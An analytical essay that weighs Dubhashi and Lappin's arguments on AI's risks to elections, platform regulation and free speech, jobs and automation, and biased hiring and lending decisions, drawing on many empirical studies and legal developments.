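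Chatbots can also move voters in real campaigns. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about ten points. But the researchers paid people to hold these conversations, whereas a campaign would have to persuade voters to spend several minutes talking to its chatbot.

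The sceptics' case also depends on attention. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded? Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, argue that there was already far more false content than people read, and that demand limits its influence, so producing more changes little. They add that deceivers did not need better-quality content, because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough.

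Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Video generators have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the argument about quality more than the argument about demand. However, the argument about demand does not cover chatbots that people choose to consult.

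Lappin fears general doubt more than belief in any particular fake, and some direct evidence supports this concern. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) showed more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's false claim that the story was fake. The denial won back support when the scandal was presented as text, but not when it was presented as video. If people stop trusting video too, politicians may also be able to win back support by denying scandals caught on video.

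### Treating posts as publication

Dubhashi and Lappin want governments to regulate platforms with the kinds of law that already apply to print and broadcasting, including truth in advertising and bans on racist incitement. Their proposal depends on treating a post on an open platform as published material, because it is available to the public like a newspaper article or a radio programme. A telephone company is not responsible for what callers say because the calls are private. The case for treating a post as published is even stronger when an algorithm shows it to a million people who never asked for it.

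Platforms are less like newspapers when it comes to responsibility for checking material before publication. An editor can read every article in a newspaper, but Facebook has too many posts for anyone to do the same. If a platform were as liable as a newspaper, it would have to delete anything doubtful or stop accepting posts from strangers. It could more reasonably be held responsible for the advertisements it sells and the posts it chooses to amplify.

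Truth-in-advertising law also has a gap in election advertising, where Dubhashi and Lappin need it most. Britain's advertising regulator does not police claims in election advertisements, and American federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring candidates' advertisements. Extending the existing rules to platforms would therefore cover false claims about products but not a candidate's false claims about an opponent's record.

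### The free-speech objection

To enforce a law against disinformation, someone must decide what is false, and that person may be an official with a stake in the decision. *How to respond to disinformation while protecting free speech* (2021), by MacKenzie Common and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute, is one of the best sources for this objection. It is very probably the work that Dubhashi and Lappin cite as a balanced approach.

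Pakistani rules from 2020 treat content as false if the regulator deems it false. Vietnam's cybersecurity law forbids "distorting history". After the Vietnamese government took Facebook's local servers offline for seven weeks, the company agreed to censor more "anti-state" posts. Amnesty International later reported a 983 percent rise in restrictions under local law.

Democracies have also imposed far-reaching restrictions. In 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. FIRE, an American free-speech group, notes that the ban also required search engines to remove the outlets' results and platforms to delete users' reposts. Many people distrust the politicians who would write such rules. In a 2020 survey across 40 media markets, 40 percent of respondents named their own country's government, politicians or parties as the source of false information that worried them most,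 while only 10 percent named foreign governments.

In the United States the objection is also constitutional. The First Amendment protects most hate speech, and since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the state may punish incitement only if it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement's falsity does not by itself remove protection. Under Section 230, a 1996 statute, platforms are not treated as the publishers of their users' posts, whereas Dubhashi and Lappin classify them as publishers. Congress could repeal Section 230, but the First Amendment would still apply.

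American broadcasting law would not help much either. The Fairness Doctrine once required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues, but regulators dropped it in 1987. Literary Hub's *How Big Tech Helps Promote Disinformation* links the repeal to the rise of the radio host Rush Limbaugh and later Fox News, though the doctrine would not have covered Fox News because it is a cable channel.

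*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) may leave one opening for regulation. The Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression when the platform applies its own standards, but left open the status of algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Those algorithms are close to what Dubhashi and Lappin describe.

They reply that free societies have long had such rules for print and broadcasting. This is a good answer to the view that any legal limit ends free speech, since Germany and Britain both ban racist incitement. Leaving the matter to the companies does not guarantee stable rules. Das and Hennig report that after Meta loosened its moderation in the United States in 2025, it suggested that the change would eventually apply abroad.

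The reply works much better for hate speech than for disinformation. A court can judge whether a post incites racial hatred without settling a scientific or political dispute, and has decades of cases to guide it. Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation considers disinformation a concept of little use, because discussing it turns into a debate about free speech, where the absolutists have some good arguments.

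### What Common and Nielsen recommend

Common and Nielsen are more cautious than Dubhashi and Lappin. They deal with disinformation and hardly at all with hate speech, and they do not propose to treat platforms as publishers. They prefer measures that add information, such as fact-checks, labels, media literacy and support for independent news. Where a state does restrict speech, it should have to show that the restriction

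- has a clear and precise basis in law;
- is necessary to protect another fundamental value;
- is proportionate to the threat.

They also want platforms to follow international human rights standards, disclose removal orders from governments, and accept independent oversight of their moderation. They would use automated moderation sparingly, because software that makes mistakes with pornography will make more with political content.

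Their caution comes partly from early studies of exposure. These studies, from around 2020, found that identified "fake news" made up about 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media consumption, and that a small group of people made most of the visits to such websites. Broad restrictions would therefore affect much legitimate speech to reach a small amount of falsehood.

Common and Nielsen somewhat overstate the evidence when they say that the gentler measures have a proven record. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) found no measure that was at once well studied, very effective and easy to scale. The effect of a label, for example, can depend on its wording.

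### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest test of binding rules for platforms. Since August 2023, it has applied to the biggest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, let researchers study their data, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. But the act does not treat platforms as publishers. They are exempt from liability for a user's illegal post until they know of it, and the act does not make false statements illegal.

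The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and two years later fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected that X sold blue check marks as a sign of verification, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and put obstacles in the way of researchers. The fine did not concern what X lets its users say. X challenged it in court, and the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the act, from entering the country.

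In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot built into X, and widened its inquiry into X's recommendation algorithm. In February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the act because they were addictive. These cases are much closer to Dubhashi and Lappin's complaint than the first fine was. They concern product design, so the Commission can pursue much of them without ruling on whether any post is true.

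### Personal data and surveillance

Data protection law limits what data a company may collect and use, so regulators do not have to judge whether content is true. The Digital Services Act bans advertisements targeted at children through profiling, or at anyone through sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Since October 2025, separate EU rules have required labels on political advertisements and restricted how they are targeted. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. This closes one route for manipulation, but it also deprives small parties of a cheap way to reach voters. Because the evidence that personalised persuasion works is weak, such rules will probably do more to protect privacy than elections.

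Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in 2021 about commercial and political manipulation through personal data, which is different from state surveillance. The publisher's description of Lappin's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025) does not list surveillance among the book's policy topics. Limits on data collection would still offer some protection against governments, since officials cannot obtain data from a company that never collected it.

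## Jobs and biased decisions

Job losses have been part of Lappin's case from the start. In 2017, after dismissing the singularity, Dubhashi and Lappin called the automation of work a "very real and substantive threat". They cited reports that up to half of the jobs in Western economies such as the United States and Sweden could disappear over the next few decades, and they thought highly educated people, from accountants to medical and legal consultants, were at risk too. They also expected a much wider wealth gap between the people who design, build, sell and own AI systems and everyone else, and wrote that no government had a plausible plan for the upheaval.

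The viewpoint doesn't name the reports, but the figure is close to the best-known estimate of the time. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether machines could take over 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgments to 702. The 47 percent is an estimate of what machines might become able to do, not a prediction of how many jobs employers will cut.

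The result also depends on treating each occupation as a single unit. A bookkeeper may spend the morning on entries that software could make and the afternoon calming a client. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported, and found only 9 percent of jobs at high risk. Both estimates are older than large language models, so neither is much of a guide now, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the 50 percent figure always was.

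### Do new jobs replace the old ones?

Dubhashi and Lappin discuss the usual objection that technology has always created new jobs for the people it displaced. Unemployed farm workers, for example, eventually found work in factories. Economists call the loss of jobs the displacement effect and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) gives telephone operators and software designers as examples of reinstatement.

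Dubhashi and Lappin reply, following the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, that AI is a general-purpose technology, which affects many parts of the economy at once. This is a weak reply, because steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies too. According to the IMF article, hardly anyone would still have a job if 200 years of new technology had caused ever-rising unemployment. Dubhashi and Lappin also cite the economist David Autor on deep structural changes in the economy. But Autor mainly argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that commentators overstate how far machines replace people and overlook how much machines raise the value of the remaining work.

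Lappin also makes a stronger claim in the same passage, that no form of employment is immune to automation. Farm workers could move to factories because people could still do many tasks there that machines couldn't. If AI learned each new task as fast as people did, displaced workers would have nowhere to move. But Lappin's claim requires AI that flexible, and he argues that current systems do badly on unfamiliar tasks. If he is right about their limits, more work should be left for people than his claim implies.

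History better supports a more modest version of the argument, that workers can suffer for a long time before conditions improve. The mechanisation of weaving ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers in the 19th century, and many of them survived on collapsing wages and 18-hour days. Output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and wages caught up only after the middle of the century. Such a delay can last longer than a working life, which is reason enough for a government to prepare even if the new jobs do arrive.

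Lappin may since have changed his mind about the scale of the change, but the evidence is inconclusive. In October 2025 he wrote that AI's successes were "transforming most aspects" of the environments in which people live and work. Quillette also lists an apparently later essay of his with the one-line summary "The digital revolution is not remaking the world as the industrial one did." That could mean that digital technology matters less than steam did, which would be a retreat from his 2017 position. It could equally mean that digital technology destroys old jobs without creating mass employment the way factories did, which would make his 2017 warning more serious.

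### Employment data from 2025 and 2026

American employers had over 12 million more people on their payrolls in late 2025 than in early 2017. Job losses on anything like the scale forecast had not begun by then, but the forecast covers "the next few decades", so this doesn't refute it.

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, whose book supplied much of the 2017 argument, worked with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen to study records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent, relative to less exposed work, since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly does the task itself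 rather than helping a person do it.

AI is not the only possible cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The three economists partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effects of anything that affects the whole firm equally. But a firm short of money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

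In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found a similar pattern in different data, covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people rather than laying off many more.

Studies of whole labour markets find very little effect from AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time, and the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues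 at Yale's Budget Lab, found no discernible disruption of the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

These results are compatible with the payroll data. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment removes about 0.26 percent of all jobs, which is too small to stand out in national totals. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, in *Labor market impacts of AI*, likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some evidence that hiring of young people had slowed. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, though the result agrees with the independent work.

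AI adoption is still limited. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Fortune reported in December that a quarter of American businesses use it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to reorganize the work around it, so AI's small effects on jobs so far are weak evidence about its effects in the 2030s. Most of the studies also look at chatbots, whereas AI agents that can finish a day's work unaided are a more direct substitute for an employee.

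For now, the data support a narrower worry than the one from 2017. Companies seem to be keeping their experienced staff but hiring fewer junior staff. This could become a larger problem later, because experienced staff have to start as junior staff.

### People working with machines

Dubhashi and Lappin saw some hope in partnership between people and machines, an idea they took from the journalist John Markoff. They wrote that the strongest chess player of the time was a human team using computers. They also expected a doctor using Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to diagnose and treat patients better than either could alone. But they had doubts about how well such partnerships would work, and did not think they were an adequate answer to the social problems of automation.

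Their caution was justified. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where the person was better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better, presumably because people overrule good advice.

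Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the Watson example directly in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If AI now reads scans far better than doctors do, as Lappin wrote in 2025, the doctor's contribution to that task is shrinking.

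A successful partnership can also eliminate jobs. Suppose ten accountants with AI can do the work of fifteen. Their firm will need all ten only if its clients want 50 percent more accounting. Sometimes demand does grow. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, although AI had been reading scans well for years. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and cheaper scans lead doctors to order more.

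### What public investment would have to cover

In 2025, Lappin proposed public investment in services and other work as a remedy, but Taylor & Francis gives no cost, funding source or starting date for it.

The cost depends almost entirely on which forecast is right. The United States has about 160 million workers. If AI displaced 1 percent of them and the government employed them all at $60,000 a year each, including overheads, the bill would be

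1,600,000 × $60,000 = $96 billion a year.

A rich country can afford that. If half of all jobs disappeared, the same policy would cost $4.8 trillion, or about two thirds of what the federal government spent in 2025. Much of that government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, so its income would fall at the same time. It would have to tax profits or wealth instead, and many of the profits would belong to a few companies. Other countries would also face the problem that most of these companies are American.

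Some economists doubt that governments need a new programme. Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that the solutions to economic insecurity already exist and that more productive technology makes them easier to implement. At any given time, most Americans have no job because they are children, pensioners or carers, and society already supports them, if imperfectly. Bruenig's approach is more concrete than Lappin's proposal, since unemployment benefits and public healthcare have known costs and offices to run them.

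But existing benefits fit the current evidence badly. American unemployment insurance depends on previous earnings, so a graduate who can't find a job usually gets nothing. Public jobs and training places would reach that graduate, which is a good argument for Lappin's version. They would take years to set up, though, so a government that waited for mass unemployment would act too late. A government could start now with a small programme for young people that expands automatically if their employment keeps falling.

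In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames 40 years of digital technology for greater inequality and a polarised labour market. He wants to redirect AI away from excessive automation and towards "pro-worker AI". Knowable Magazine reports that he and Simon Johnson also call for government intervention and retraining. But it is hard to predict which products will help workers and which will replace them, since the same coding assistant can do both.

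Politics may be a greater obstacle than economics to the investment Lappin proposes. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that America's inequality of wealth and political power will magnify the damage from AI. If he is right, the people who gain most from automation would be well placed to block the taxes needed for that investment, and Lappin's proposals on corporate power would have to come first.

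### How skewed data leads to unequal decisions

AI also affects people's work and income when it judges their applications. Taylor & Francis give no specific remedy for the biased decisions on Lappin's list. (Neither the publisher's announcement nor the joint texts of 2017 and 2021 contain a position on autonomous weapons.)

A lending example shows how the bias can arise without any prejudice on the part of the programmer. Suppose that a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers with short credit histories. Of these, 900 were born in the country, and 20 percent of them defaulted. The other 100 were recent immigrants, whose histories were short only because they had just arrived, and 5 percent of them defaulted. A model that sees only the length of the credit history learns a single rate for everyone:

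(180 + 5) ÷ 1,000 = 18.5 percent.

If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, it turns away all the immigrants, although 95 in every 100 would have repaid. Adding more immigrants to the data would not be enough, because even with 500 borrowers from each group the predicted risk would be 12.5 percent. The bank needs better information, such as a record of rent payments, to tell good risks from bad ones. It could also give the model each applicant's national origin, but American law forbids lenders to use that.

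Bias can also come from training a model to predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that selected patients for extra medical help. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

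### Audits of hiring and lending

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on otherwise identical CVs and had three language models match them to real job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests, and women's names in only 11 percent.

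Other models behave differently. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five well-known chatbots score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, while Black men got lower ones. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. AI systems therefore don't all share one bias that can be corrected, and an audit of one product reveals little about another.

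Human recruiters are not neutral either. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Software is easier to test, because an auditor can run the same CV through it a thousand times. But if many employers buy the same product, one flaw can shut a person out of all of them.

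A popular safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it in up to 90 percent of cases.

Some bias in lending may be easier to reduce. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications with the applicant's race added. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions largely removed the gap. This instruction is easy to add, but a lender will only add it after someone has checked for bias.

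### Legal remedies

Discrimination law already covers decisions made by software. American employers can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if they meant no harm, unless they can justify it as necessary for the job. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio is 0.67. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in May 2025 allowed applicants over 40 to proceed together against a company that sells hiring software. This matters because the seller can fix a flaw for every employer at once.

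In Europe, data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act's more detailed duties for hiring and credit systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission has proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024 and postponed it the following year. California's rules on automated hiring have been in force since October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

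New York City has had the most direct test of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The city's law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by declaring that a person makes the final decision, even if that person nearly always follows the software.
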